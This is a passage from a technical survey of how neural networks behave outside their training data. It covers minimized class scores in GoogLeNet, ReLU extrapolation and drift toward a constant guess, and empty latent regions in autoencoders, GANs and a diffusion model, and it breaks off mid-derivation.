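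These departures from the simplex concern similarity, and high similarity between some classes doesn't imply that others are opposites. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) found that the most similar class vectors in eight networks shared categories far more specific than "animal" or "artifact". However, their method keeps only the strongest similarities, so it could not have detected an opposite pair. Filus and Żarski did measure low similarities, averaging each class's cosines with the 5 percent of classes least like it. These averages fell early in training, as the least similar classes moved further apart, and then rose part of the way back, which they interpret as a move towards right angles.

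Even after an apparent collapse, the features can retain a lot of information about the photographs. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five and trained a network on the merged labels until the features of each class seemed to coincide. They could still recover the original ten categories, without using their labels, by clustering the features on the small differences that remained. They conclude that these differences reflect the structure of the input data. This result supports the view that unconstrained outputs carry meaning in the sense of similarity, and that much of this meaning comes from the inputs.

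If two dog breeds have similar class vectors, reversing one vector also lowers the other breed's score. The highest-scoring classes should then be those least like dogs, which are more likely to be unrelated objects than opposites.

### Images that minimize a class score

The most extensive attempt to see what lies at the negative end of a class score is B. Badger's informal web article *Input Generation II*. Badger tried two ways of finding the opposite of a class in GoogLeNet, a classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

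Badger began by generating an image that maximized the score of a class, such as "stoplight", and taking the class with the lowest score on that image as its opposite. Many different starting classes produced the same few opposites, which usually had no apparent relation to the starting class. Badger attributes this to many scores lying close to the minimum, which makes the choice among them nearly arbitrary. The ideal geometry predicts such near-ties, because all the wrong classes have the same score at a class mean. A class whose score happens to be slightly low on every image would then be chosen as the opposite of many different classes.

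The other method was to generate an image that makes the score of the class itself as low as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and calculates how each pixel affects the score. It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this many times, with some blurring to suppress meaningless fine patterns. Badger then labelled the finished image with whichever class GoogLeNet scored highest. Some of the results were:

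| Class with minimized score | Resulting image |
|---|---|
| Border collie | Bloodhound |
| Ibizan hound | Tibetan mastiff |
| Tibetan mastiff | Terrier |
| Green snake | A mixture, with an axolotl's gills and a crocodile's feet and scales |
| Toilet paper | Syringe |
| Piano | Parts of several insects |
| Bonnet | Something like a burning mousetrap spring |

Nearly every dog class gave a recognizable dog, often with contrasting features. For example, large, long-haired dogs without visible ears gave small, thin dogs with upright ears. Snakes usually gave lizards, crocodiles or amphibians, and some birds gave fish. Many other images were mixtures of several objects.

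The relation was rarely symmetric. The Ibizan hound led to the Tibetan mastiff, but the mastiff led to a terrier. A meaningful scale can produce this pattern. Suppose only size matters, with the terrier at 1, the Ibizan hound at 4 and the mastiff at 10. The mastiff is furthest from the Ibizan hound, but the terrier is furthest from the mastiff. The method would be finding the far end of a scale, whereas people usually expect opposites to be mutual, like hot and cold.

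### Why a dog might give another dog

The results for dogs conflict with the prediction from similarity that the reverse of a dog should be unlike a dog. One possible reason is that no image can reach the exact reverse. GoogLeNet's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. An image can lower a class score only by avoiding features with positive weights for the class and activating features with negative ones.

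A made-up head with three features shows what difference this makes:

| Class | Weight on "dog face" | Weight on "spotted coat" | Weight on "spout" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Dalmatian | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Teapot | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The husky and dalmatian vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.43. The reverse of the husky vector is (−3, 2, 1), which gives the dalmatian a score of −6 and the teapot a score of 6, so the answer is "teapot". But a real image cannot have a dog face at strength −3. Among the features it can have, a spotted coat lowers the husky score twice as much as a spout of the same strength. An image with a spotted coat at strength 2 and nothing else scores −4 for husky, 4 for dalmatian and 0 for teapot, so the answer is "dalmatian".

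Training gives a reason to expect such weights. When a photograph doesn't show a husky, gradient descent subtracts the photograph's features from the husky weights, in proportion to the probability the network gives to "husky". If that probability is 0.02 for a dalmatian and 0.00001 for a teapot, the dalmatian pushes the husky weights down 2,000 times as strongly. Photographs of huskies push the weights of shared features, such as a dog face, back up. This leaves negative weights on the features that distinguish other dogs from huskies. On this account, the negative end of a class score represents the traits that distinguish the classes most easily confused with it.

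This explanation also fits the lizards that came from minimizing snake scores, but it fits birds less well. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so minimizing a bird's score should have produced another bird rather than a fish. Researchers could test the explanation without generating images by checking whether the most negative weights of each dog class in GoogLeNet's head belong to features that other dogs activate. They could also retrain the network with all dog breeds merged into one class. Minimizing that class's score should then produce an animal that the network easily confuses with dogs, perhaps a wolf or a fox.

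A simpler explanation is that ImageNet contains many dogs. Malashin and colleagues count 123 domestic animals among its 1,000 classes, most of them dog breeds. A class picked at random would be a dog about 12 percent of the time, and generated images might show dogs more often than that. If that were the reason, the piano and snake classes would often give dogs too. Badger's examples suggest that they don't, but counting the dogs among the results for all the other classes would settle the question.

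### What the images need to be compared with

Badger judged the images without a blind test. Almost any two dog breeds differ in size, coat or ears, so an observer who knows which class score was minimized can find a contrast in nearly every case. A stricter test would name a breed, show people its image mixed with those for several other breeds, and ask them to pick the one that looks like the named breed's opposite. Their accuracy could then be compared with the known rate for random guessing.

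The experiment also lacks a random direction for comparison. Olah and colleagues address this problem for hidden layers in *Feature Visualization* (2017), where they generate images that strongly activate parts of GoogLeNet. One earlier group had found random directions as meaningful as individual units, while another had found individual units interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues write that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than individual units. A recognizable dog at the negative end of a class score is therefore weak evidence unless random combinations of the 1,000 scores give recognizable animals less often.

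Minimizing a class score also doesn't necessarily make that class less probable. The husky score can fall because all 1,000 scores fall together, and if they fall by the same amount, the softmax probability of husky doesn't change. This cannot explain everything Badger saw, because several other scores rose while the green snake score fell. But any contribution from a common drop would be similar for every class and would have nothing to do with opposites.

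Minimizing the probability instead would remove the common drop but create a different problem. Olah and colleagues found that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the alternatives unlikely. Similarly, an image can make "husky" improbable by containing a very clear teapot, without any feature that counts against huskies. Minimizing the husky score minus the average of all the scores would avoid the common drop and reward a single clear alternative less strongly.

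Studies of hidden units raise the same question about what the negative end means. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimization can produce a very negative example for a unit as well as a very positive one, and shows such images alongside the photographs that activate the unit least. For a hidden unit followed by a ReLU, the negative end is even less constrained than for a class score, because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero. The rest of the network receives the same signal whether the unit is slightly or extremely negative.

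*DiG-IN* (2023) describes a unit whose low activation stands for an absence. It uses an image generator to produce realistic pictures that raise or lower a unit's activation. The unit responded to dry grass in pictures of prairie chickens, although the grass isn't part of the bird. Raising its activation added more dry grass, and lowering it removed the grass without adding wet grass, snow or anything else that might count as the opposite. However, a generator trained on real photographs can add structure of its own, and Olah and colleagues warn that with such methods it may be unclear what came from the network under study.

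The starting image may explain why this result differs from Badger's. In a picture that contains dry grass, removing the grass is enough to lower the activation. Random noise contains no husky to remove, so the procedure can push the husky score far down only by adding something with negative weights for that class.

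## What does a network output when its inputs leave the training range?

Two studies of what networks output far from their training data seem to contradict each other. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the outputs of ReLU networks continue in straight lines, so they can grow without limit. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that outputs approach a fixed value, the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

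### Straight lines away from the data

A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. A network of such units therefore computes a function made of linear pieces. For example, the function

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

matches $x^2$ at 0, 1 and 2. Above 1, no unit switches on or off any more, so the output keeps rising by 3 per step. At 10 it is 28, although $x^2$ is 100. Below 0, both units are off and the output stays at 0.

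Every ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually become linear in any direction. Xu and colleagues show how soon this happens. Take a direction $v$ and a point $x_0 = tv$ on the ray from the origin. As $t$ grows,

$$f(x_0 + hv) - f(x_0) \to \beta_v\, h$$

for any $h > 0$, where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, under the assumptions behind the kernel formula. In experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

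A ReLU network can therefore be accurate far from its data only if the true function is nearly linear along each ray. In the experiments, ReLU networks continued linear functions well but failed to continue quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, could continue a tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units could continue a quadratic function, but four-layer ones could not.

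Designers can also build the nonlinearity a task needs into the architecture. A standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a graph repeatedly adds distances and takes the smallest sum. If the network's architecture takes the minimum, its trained parts need to learn only addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks predicted well on graphs whose sizes, structures and distances differed from those in training, whereas networks that took a sum in place of the minimum did not. The choice mattered less inside the training range.

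### Drift towards the best constant guess

In experiments mainly on photographs, Kang and colleagues found that a network's predictions became more alike as its inputs became less like the training data. The predictions approached what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input.

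For squared error, the best constant guess is the mean of the targets. A guess $c$ has average loss $\frac1N\sum_i (c-y_i)^2$ on targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the derivative of this loss with respect to $c$ is zero when $c$ equals the mean of the targets. For targets 1, 2 and 6, the best guess is 3.

For cross-entropy, the best constant guess is the class frequencies. If $q_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training data and $p_i$ is the probability the network always gives it, the average gradient for that class's logit is $p_i - q_i$, which is zero when $p_i = q_i$. If the training data has 60 cats, 30 dogs and 10 trucks, the best constant guess is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logits could be the logarithms of these numbers plus any common constant, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

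The experiments covered eight datasets, three losses, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifted inputs included sketches of ImageNet classes, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and skin images from other countries. To measure each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier separated them, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the best constant guess.

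A simpler explanation for the cross-entropy results would be that all the logits shrink towards zero. This would make the probabilities equal, which matches the class frequencies when the classes are balanced. The results with other losses count against this explanation. Networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty gave larger uncertainties on shifted inputs. In another task, the network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes, which was +1 for the right class and −4 for a wrong one. The predictions moved towards the mean reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is far from zero.

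The evidence from text is weaker. It comes from a single dataset of product reviews, and Kang and colleagues strengthened the shift by keeping only new reviews that the model had misclassified. Predictions on such reviews may be less certain than usual for reasons unrelated to the shift.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, and the activations from training inputs largely lie along them. Activations from unfamiliar inputs lie along them less, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, it was close to the best constant guess.

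They support part of this with a proof for deep ReLU classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. If the network has a single bias at the end, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias approximates the best constant guess only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger activations and outputs further from the constant than ordinary digits did. In networks that estimated age from face photographs, blurring moved the predictions towards the constant, but scattered noise raised the predicted age. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the output reflected a meaningful feature, although the noise had nothing to do with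 age.

### When each result applies

Xu and colleagues move away from the training data by making an input vector longer while keeping its direction fixed. In Kang's experiments, shifts mostly change an input's direction, because the images have pixel values in a fixed range. Kang's proofs also assume that no input exceeds a fixed length.

A linear function can show both effects. Suppose the training inputs are $u$ and $-u$, where $u$ has length 1, with targets 2.5 and −1.5. The mean target is 0.5. If the weights start at zero, training gives $f(x) = 0.5 + 2\,u\cdot x$, which a ReLU network can compute with two units.

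| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| $u$ | 2.5 |
| $10u$ | 20.5 |
| Length 1, perpendicular to $u$ | 0.5 |
| Length 10, perpendicular to $u$ | 0.5 |

The output grows linearly as the input moves further along $u$ and approaches the mean target as the input turns away from $u$. In a high-dimensional space, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to $u$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with $u$. A random input of length 1 would therefore give an output within about 0.04 of the mean. This may be why outputs drift towards a constant when inputs are high-dimensional.

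If the input is long enough, linear growth dominates again unless the slope is exactly zero. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every positive $t$, so even a very small output grows in proportion to the length of the input. In a classifier, this growth pushes the predicted probabilities toward certainty. If the cat and dog logits along some ray are $0.5t$ and $0.2t$, the probability of "cat" is 0.57 at $t=1$ and 0.998 at $t=20$, whatever the input shows.

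Layer normalization, which many transformers use, rescales each list of activations to a standard size, so later activations don't grow without limit as the input gets larger. The linear theorem therefore doesn't directly describe these networks. In small image networks, Kang and colleagues found similar drift towards the constant with and without normalization.

### What networks learn from a single image

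Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, reduced the training data to one handwritten 7. Each network had to reproduce this image from itself. Infinitely many functions do so, including the identity function, which returns every image unchanged, and a constant function that always returns the 7. The networks all reproduced the 7 but differed on new images:

| Network | Typical output for a new image |
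|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 or 2 layers | Largely random noise |
| Fully connected, deeper | Nearly the same image every time |
| Convolutional, up to about 5 layers | Nearly the new image, with flaws at the borders |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Outlines, as from an edge detector |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The 7 |

The random noise comes from the initialization. For a fully connected network with one layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that the output is

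$$f(x) = \Pi_\parallel(x) + R\,\Pi_\perp(x)$$

where $\Pi_\parallel(x)$ is the part of the new image that points along the training image, $\Pi_\perp(x)$ is the rest, and $R$ contains the random starting weights. The network returns the first part correctly and turns the rest into noise, because training never changed the weights that act on it.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so one image constrains it much more. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights for a greyscale image, while a 28 by 28 image has 784 positions, each with its own target. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single convolutional layer learns the exact identity function if the patches at these positions vary enough to determine all 25 weights. The outputs for new images never enter the loss, but here the architecture and the one training image determine them completely.

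With 20 layers, the random starting weights blur the input so much that a simple classifier could not recognize digits from the activations beyond the sixth layer. After training, the network outputs the 7 for any input, building it inwards from the borders of the image. Because the 7 is the only training target, it is also the mean target and so the best constant guess. The convolutional networks with about five layers fit the same example with the same loss but don't output the 7 for every input.

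Like greater depth, larger filters and smaller training images favoured the constant function. The way the initial weights were set also had a large effect. More data removed some of these differences. After training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network reproduced even non-digit images fairly well, but fully connected networks with 1 or 10 layers still failed on them.

### Supervised and unsupervised training compared

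None of these experiments tests whether unsupervised training leaves more structure outside the training range than supervised training does. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, offer the closest matched comparison. They used 17 methods to train more than 2,000 models to infer properties of an image, such as an object's size and position. To test extrapolation, they withheld one end of the range of most properties:

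| Dataset | Images | Withheld values |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Simple flat shapes | 2 of 6 sizes, 8 of 40 orientations, 7 of 32 positions on each axis |
| Shapes3D | Rendered objects in a room | 2 of 10 colours for floor, wall and object, 2 of 8 sizes, 3 of 15 viewing angles |
| CelebGlow | Faces made by an image generator | 2 of 6 levels of smiling, blondness and age |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robotic finger | 1 of 6 colours, 1 of 3 heights, 1 of 3 background colours, 4 of 40 positions on each axis |

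About 30 percent of the images remained for training on the first, second and fourth of these datasets, and each test image had at least one withheld value. Other tests withheld values in the middle of the range (interpolation) or combinations of familiar values (composition). For comparison, a random split withheld images without regard to their properties.

The supervised networks learned the properties directly from labels. The unsupervised method, β-VAE, is an autoencoder whose loss encourages the numbers in its code to vary independently. Three weakly supervised methods learned from pairs of related images. After training these four methods, Schott and colleagues froze each encoder and used labels to train a small network, the readout, that converts the encoder's codes into property values. All 17 methods therefore used labels at some stage, and those labels covered only the training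 range.

A score of 100 means perfect predictions, and 0 means an average squared error as large as the property's variance over the whole dataset. These are the extrapolation scores for some of the methods, with the random split on MPI3D in the last column:

| Method | dSprites | Shapes3D | CelebGlow | MPI3D | MPI3D, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (unsupervised) | 18.3 | 34.4 | 43.5 | −9.9 | 79.4 |
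| Ada-GVAE (weakly supervised) | 51.2 | 37.6 | 44.5 | −3.6 | 64.5 |
| SlowVAE (weakly supervised) | 66.7 | 32.8 | 43.7 | −31.5 | 89.0 |
| PCL (weakly supervised) | 63.0 | 29.8 | −48.4 | −4.1 | 95.8 |
| Convolutional network (supervised) | 57.7 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 18.3 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-50 (supervised) | 56.9 | 62.8 | 48.6 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs | 62.0 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 99.8 |

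The plain convolutional network is the best match for β-VAE because their encoders have the same design, and it scored higher than β-VAE on all four datasets. Two weakly supervised methods beat the convolutional network on dSprites, but none did on the other datasets. Some scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 for the convolutional network on Shapes3D. The scores combine all the properties, including those with familiar values, so a score of 50 doesn't mean a model got halfway to the withheld values.

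Networks can also do poorly on gaps inside the training range. On MPI3D, the convolutional network scored 26.3 for interpolation and 34.7 for composition, but on Shapes3D every method scored above 86 for interpolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because most of its properties are colours that appear at fixed places in the image.

The weak point was probably the encoders rather than the readout. When Schott and colleagues trained the readout on the true property values instead of codes, it scored above 99 on the withheld ranges. It did equally well when they reversed the sign of every value. So a small ReLU network can extend a scale beyond its training range, or undo the scale's reversal, if its input already places the values along a straight line. The encoders evidently didn't place the withheld values this way, though the control doesn't cover codes that stretch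 or bend the scale.

When only one property had a withheld value, the models still predicted the others fairly accurately. For the withheld property, they tended to predict values they had seen in training. Schott and colleagues measured this in the supervised and pretrained models with the ratio

$$r = \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{training mean}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{training mean}|}$$

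which was mostly below 1. They conclude that the models pull unfamiliar values towards the training mean, as the best constant guess for squared error would suggest. But the ratio doesn't show how far the pull goes. Suppose a model has seen sizes 0 to 3, with mean 1.5, and the true size is 5. Predicting the mean gives a ratio of 0, and predicting the largest familiar size gives 0.43. Both fit the finding, but in the second case the model still recognizes that the object is large.

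The models also made similar errors. On all the datasets except CelebGlow, predictions for withheld values correlated at 0.57 or more between models, even with different architectures and seeds, so random initialization alone can't explain these outputs. The predictions' correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower. This negative correlation would suggest a reversed scale only if it also held within each property. Schott and colleagues interpret the errors as a pull towards the mean.

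Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, had mixed effects on extrapolation. It raised the network's score on MPI3D from 22.0 to 54.1 but lowered it on Shapes3D from 62.8 to 46.1. On a computer-rendered version of MPI3D, the score changed little, from 14.9 to 11.2. The benefit may therefore depend on how closely the test images resemble the pretraining photographs.

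A pretrained model may also have seen the withheld sizes or positions in photographs of other objects, so it is hard to say what lies outside a large model's training range. Xu and colleagues suggest that self-supervised pretraining can help because the model may learn useful nonlinearities from a wider range of data, or may represent unfamiliar inputs similarly to familiar ones. In either case, the improvement would come from data that covered more of the range.

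### Half of a scale

Training on half of a scale is enough for a linear function without an intercept, because reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, as in the earlier regression example. The same is true of a network with tanh units and no biases.

A ReLU network has no such symmetry. For example, suppose $f(x) = a\,\text{ReLU}(x) + b\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$ starts with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.3$, and we train only these two weights on positive inputs with the target $x$. Training raises $a$ to 1, but $b$ stays at 0.3 because the second unit outputs 0 for every training input. At −1, the trained network gives 0.3, where a linear continuation would give −1. Its outputs on negative inputs depend only on the random initial value of $b$. In larger networks with biases, some units are active on both sides of zero, so training on positive inputs can change the outputs on negative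 inputs without making them correct.

This is why the conditions that Xu and colleagues give for correct extrapolation require data in opposite directions. They prove that a very wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function of $d$ inputs everywhere if it is trained on $d$ perpendicular input vectors and their negatives. If the examples are random, the network converges to the function as their number grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In experiments with linear targets, errors outside the training range were much larger when some inputs were always positive or always negative in training. They were also much larger when one input never varied, which is hyperpolation in Ord's sense.

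The single-image networks would also give different outputs for the negative of the training image. The one-layer fully connected network must return that negative, while a network that has learned the constant function would return the original 7. Zhang and colleagues measured how outputs changed as test images ranged from unrelated to the 7 to identical to it, but they did not test images negatively correlated with it.

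The evidence suggests that a network trained on photographs from half of a scale would usually output a familiar value for photographs from the missing half. Suppose a network learns to estimate temperature from outdoor photographs taken between 0 and 30 degrees, with a mean of 15, and then receives one taken at −20. It would estimate about 15 if it reverted to the constant, and 0 if it stayed at the edge of the familiar range. To estimate close to −20, it would need features that change steadily with temperature and keep changing in the same way below zero. Schott's models seldom extrapolated correctly, even with at most a third of a scale missing.

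## What do autoencoders and image generators produce from latent regions that no data occupy?

The way an image decoder is trained determines which codes it never sees in training. A plain autoencoder's decoder trains only on the codes that the encoder produces from the training photographs. If these codes all lie between 2 and 3 on some axis, the decoder's output at 10 or −2.5 doesn't affect the loss. Reversing the sign of the axis in both the encoder and the decoder also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the axis is positive.

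A variational autoencoder (VAE) also constrains where the codes lie. For each input $x$, its encoder gives the mean and spread of a normal distribution, $q(z|x)$, and the decoder receives a random code $z$ from that distribution. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the distance between the distribution of codes for $x$ and a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1)$. It pulls codes towards zero and spreads them out, but gaps can remain. Suppose cats have codes around −2 and dogs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. Zero is then almost seven standard deviations from either group's mean, so the decoder almost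 never trains there, even though $p(z)$ is highest there.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. A generator $G$ turns random codes into images, and a discriminator $D$ learns to tell these images from training images. If $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator gives that an image is a real one, the two networks compete over the value

$$V = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log D(x_i) + \log\big(1-D(G(z_i))\big)\Big)$$

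for $N$ training images $x_i$ and $N$ random codes $z_i$. The discriminator's training raises $V$, and the generator's training lowers it.

Training draws codes $z$ from the whole noise distribution, so it leaves no gaps among the likely codes. But the loss doesn't specify which code should give which image. If the codes are lists of independent standard normal numbers, rotating them all leaves their distribution unchanged. Adding a rotation before the generator's first layer therefore changes which code gives which image, but not the overall collection of images or the loss.

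Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the effect of this freedom by testing how well flat boundaries in the latent space separate faces with and without each of 40 attributes. A score of 1 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. A traditional generator scored 10.8. Adding eight layers at its input raised the score for the same input codes to 170.3, even though the images became slightly more realistic by a standard measure.

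StyleGAN, the image generator built by Karras and colleagues, uses eight fully connected layers to turn each random code $z$ into a second code $w$, from which the rest of the network makes the image. The space of $w$ codes may contain regions that no $z$ maps to, even between occupied points, and Karras and colleagues expected the generator to perform badly there. Small steps along straight lines between two $w$ codes changed the image more on average (234.0) than steps of the same size at the ends of the lines (195.9), as we would expect if the lines crossed such regions.

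### Reversing a face

Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 70,000 photographs of faces and computed the average code, $\bar w$. They then moved individual codes towards the average and out the other side:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

At $\psi = 1$ the face is unchanged, and at $\psi = 0$ it becomes an average face, which looks similar in every trained network. Negative values give an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and gender often flip.

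This is expected if the attributes vary roughly linearly with $w$. If the average face looks 35, reversing a face that looks 60 gives one that looks $2\times35-60 = 10$. Attributes that are either present or absent should reverse less consistently. Suppose a score for glasses averages 0.2, and glasses appear when it exceeds 0.5. A face with a score of 1 moves to −0.6 and loses its glasses, but a face with a score of 0.1 moves to 0.3 and still has none. Anti-faces should therefore lose glasses more reliably than they gain them.

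The published evidence can't test this prediction because it consists of example images, with no counts and no random baseline. The baseline matters because two randomly chosen faces differ in gender about half the time and usually differ in age and viewpoint too. A test of whether anti-faces are opposites would have to show that they flip these attributes more often than random codes at the same distance from the average.

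The training photographs also included both ends of each attribute, such as old and young faces. Anti-faces are therefore evidence that the generator arranges known attributes around a centre, but not that it produces opposites absent from its data. An anti-face may still have a $w$ code that no $z$ maps to, since the distribution of $w$ codes need not be symmetric.

The result of reversing a code also depends on the centre chosen. In *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022), a version of StyleGAN generates requested kinds of images, such as flower paintings. Moving a flower painting's code towards the average of all codes gradually removes the flowers, while moving it towards the average for flower paintings keeps them. If the painting's code is 5, the average for flower paintings is 4 and the average for all images is 0, then reversing the code gives 3 around the flower-painting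 average and −5 around the overall average.

### Going past the end of a scale

Part of a generator's code may have no effect on the image. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) prevented this by adding a network trained to recover some of the code from the image. The generator's loss falls when the recovery succeeds, so training raises the mutual information between code and image, which is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the code.

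Chen and colleagues trained an image generator on handwritten digits, using a code with ten categories and two numbers drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The categories came to match the ten digits with a 5 percent error rate, while one number controlled slant and the other width. In an ordinary GAN with the same kind of code, changing the category had no clear meaning. When they varied the two numbers from −2 to 2, beyond the training range, the digits remained recognizable and the changes in slant and width still made sense.

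This is evidence that codes the network never received in training carry meaning, although the researchers only inspected the images and did not measure slant or width. The loss does not fix these meanings, because mutual information stays the same if a number's sign is reversed or if slant and width trade places. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that what InfoGAN's codes represented varied from run to run.

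Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far such changes can go in BigGAN, a generator trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To imitate a simple edit such as zooming or brightening, they found the direction $v$ in latent space that minimizes the average difference between $G(z+\alpha v)$ and an edited copy of $G(z)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the edit.

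Moderate steps in latent space changed the image as intended, but large ones either stopped having an effect or gave unrealistic images. A Persian cat could be enlarged only up to a certain size. A direction that turned a red sports car blue couldn't recolour a fire engine, and nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red.

Jahanian and colleagues tested whether the training data caused these limits. Across 100 classes, they compared how much an attribute varied in the photographs with how far the edit could move it in generated images. The correlations were 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical position and 0.28 for horizontal position, so the spread of the data accounts for at most about a third of the variation between classes in how far edits could go. In a more direct test, adding shifted and zoomed digits to the training data of a digit generator extended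 the range of successful edits. Similar attempts on CIFAR-10 photographs failed.

One exception was that StyleGAN could make green faces, although its training photographs contained none. Jahanian and colleagues point out that StyleGAN can change colour while leaving other structure alone, so it may have combined familiar face shapes with an unfamiliar colour. BigGAN tended to change the content along with the colour, for example turning a dormant volcano into an erupting one.

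The quality of the generated images depends on the path taken through latent space as well as the direction. A latent vector of 128 independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$. A straight step of 20 at right angles to such a vector increases its length to about 23, which random vectors practically never have. Moving along a great circle keeps the length at 11.3. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) found that images deteriorated on long straight walks, but that curved paths, including great circles, had meaningful endpoints. Some failures at the far end of a direction may therefore result from the vector's length and be weak evidence about the concept.

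### Empty regions between sentences

The clearest failures come from text. In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) trained a VAE on restaurant reviews without sentiment labels. The VAE encoded each review as 80 numbers. One of these numbers alone indicated whether a review was positive or negative with about 75 percent accuracy, while the others were near 50 percent, the accuracy of guessing.

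They then moved this number towards the opposite sentiment and decoded the result. A separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had flipped, and a BLEU score measured how much of the original wording survived:

| Change to the code | Sentiment flipped | Overlap with the original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| To the most extreme training value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
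| Redesigned model with a filled region | 60.2% | 33.7 |

The largest change turned a complaint about a pizza without toppings into praise for the service and food in Charlotte. The direction still changed the sentiment, but the decoder no longer used the rest of the code. The result looks good as a reversal of sentiment, since a decoder that produced random reviews would flip the sentiment only about half the time in balanced data, but a reader would hardly call the new sentence the opposite of the old one.

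Even the most extreme value of the sentiment number occurred in training, so the problem is its combination with the other 79 numbers. Xu, Cheung and Cao estimated how probable each code was under the distribution of training codes, and found that larger changes to the sentiment number produced less probable codes. They also mapped which training codes lay close together. The codes of a VAE trained on images formed one connected region, while those of the text model formed many separate ones.

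Their redesigned model restricts the mean of part of the code to a triangle, and an extra loss spreads the training sentences across it. The researchers change a review's sentiment by choosing a corner of the triangle. Without the extra loss, the sentences covered the triangle poorly and only 12.3 percent of reviews changed sentiment, which supports the view that empty regions caused the failures. But the new model also used word vectors trained elsewhere, and the researchers don't claim that filling the space is the only condition for success.

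### When can a model produce an unseen combination?

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) tests an image generator on a new combination of familiar properties. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then make an image by starting from pure noise. It also receives a description, in this case two numbers for colour and size. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, so the description of a small blue circle was an unfamiliar input with no target image.

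Early in training, the model responded to that description with one of the familiar classes, depending on whether colour or size changed the pixels more. Later, its outputs shifted abruptly towards small blue circles. Park and colleagues could also produce these circles by changing the model's internal activations, before the description alone was enough. The model had therefore learned the ability before its outputs showed it, and someone who stopped training early could have concluded that it had only copied known classes.

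In Ord's terms, this is extrapolation. Write large red as (0, 0), large blue as (1, 0) and small red as (0, 1). Small blue is then

$$(1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1) - (0,0)$$

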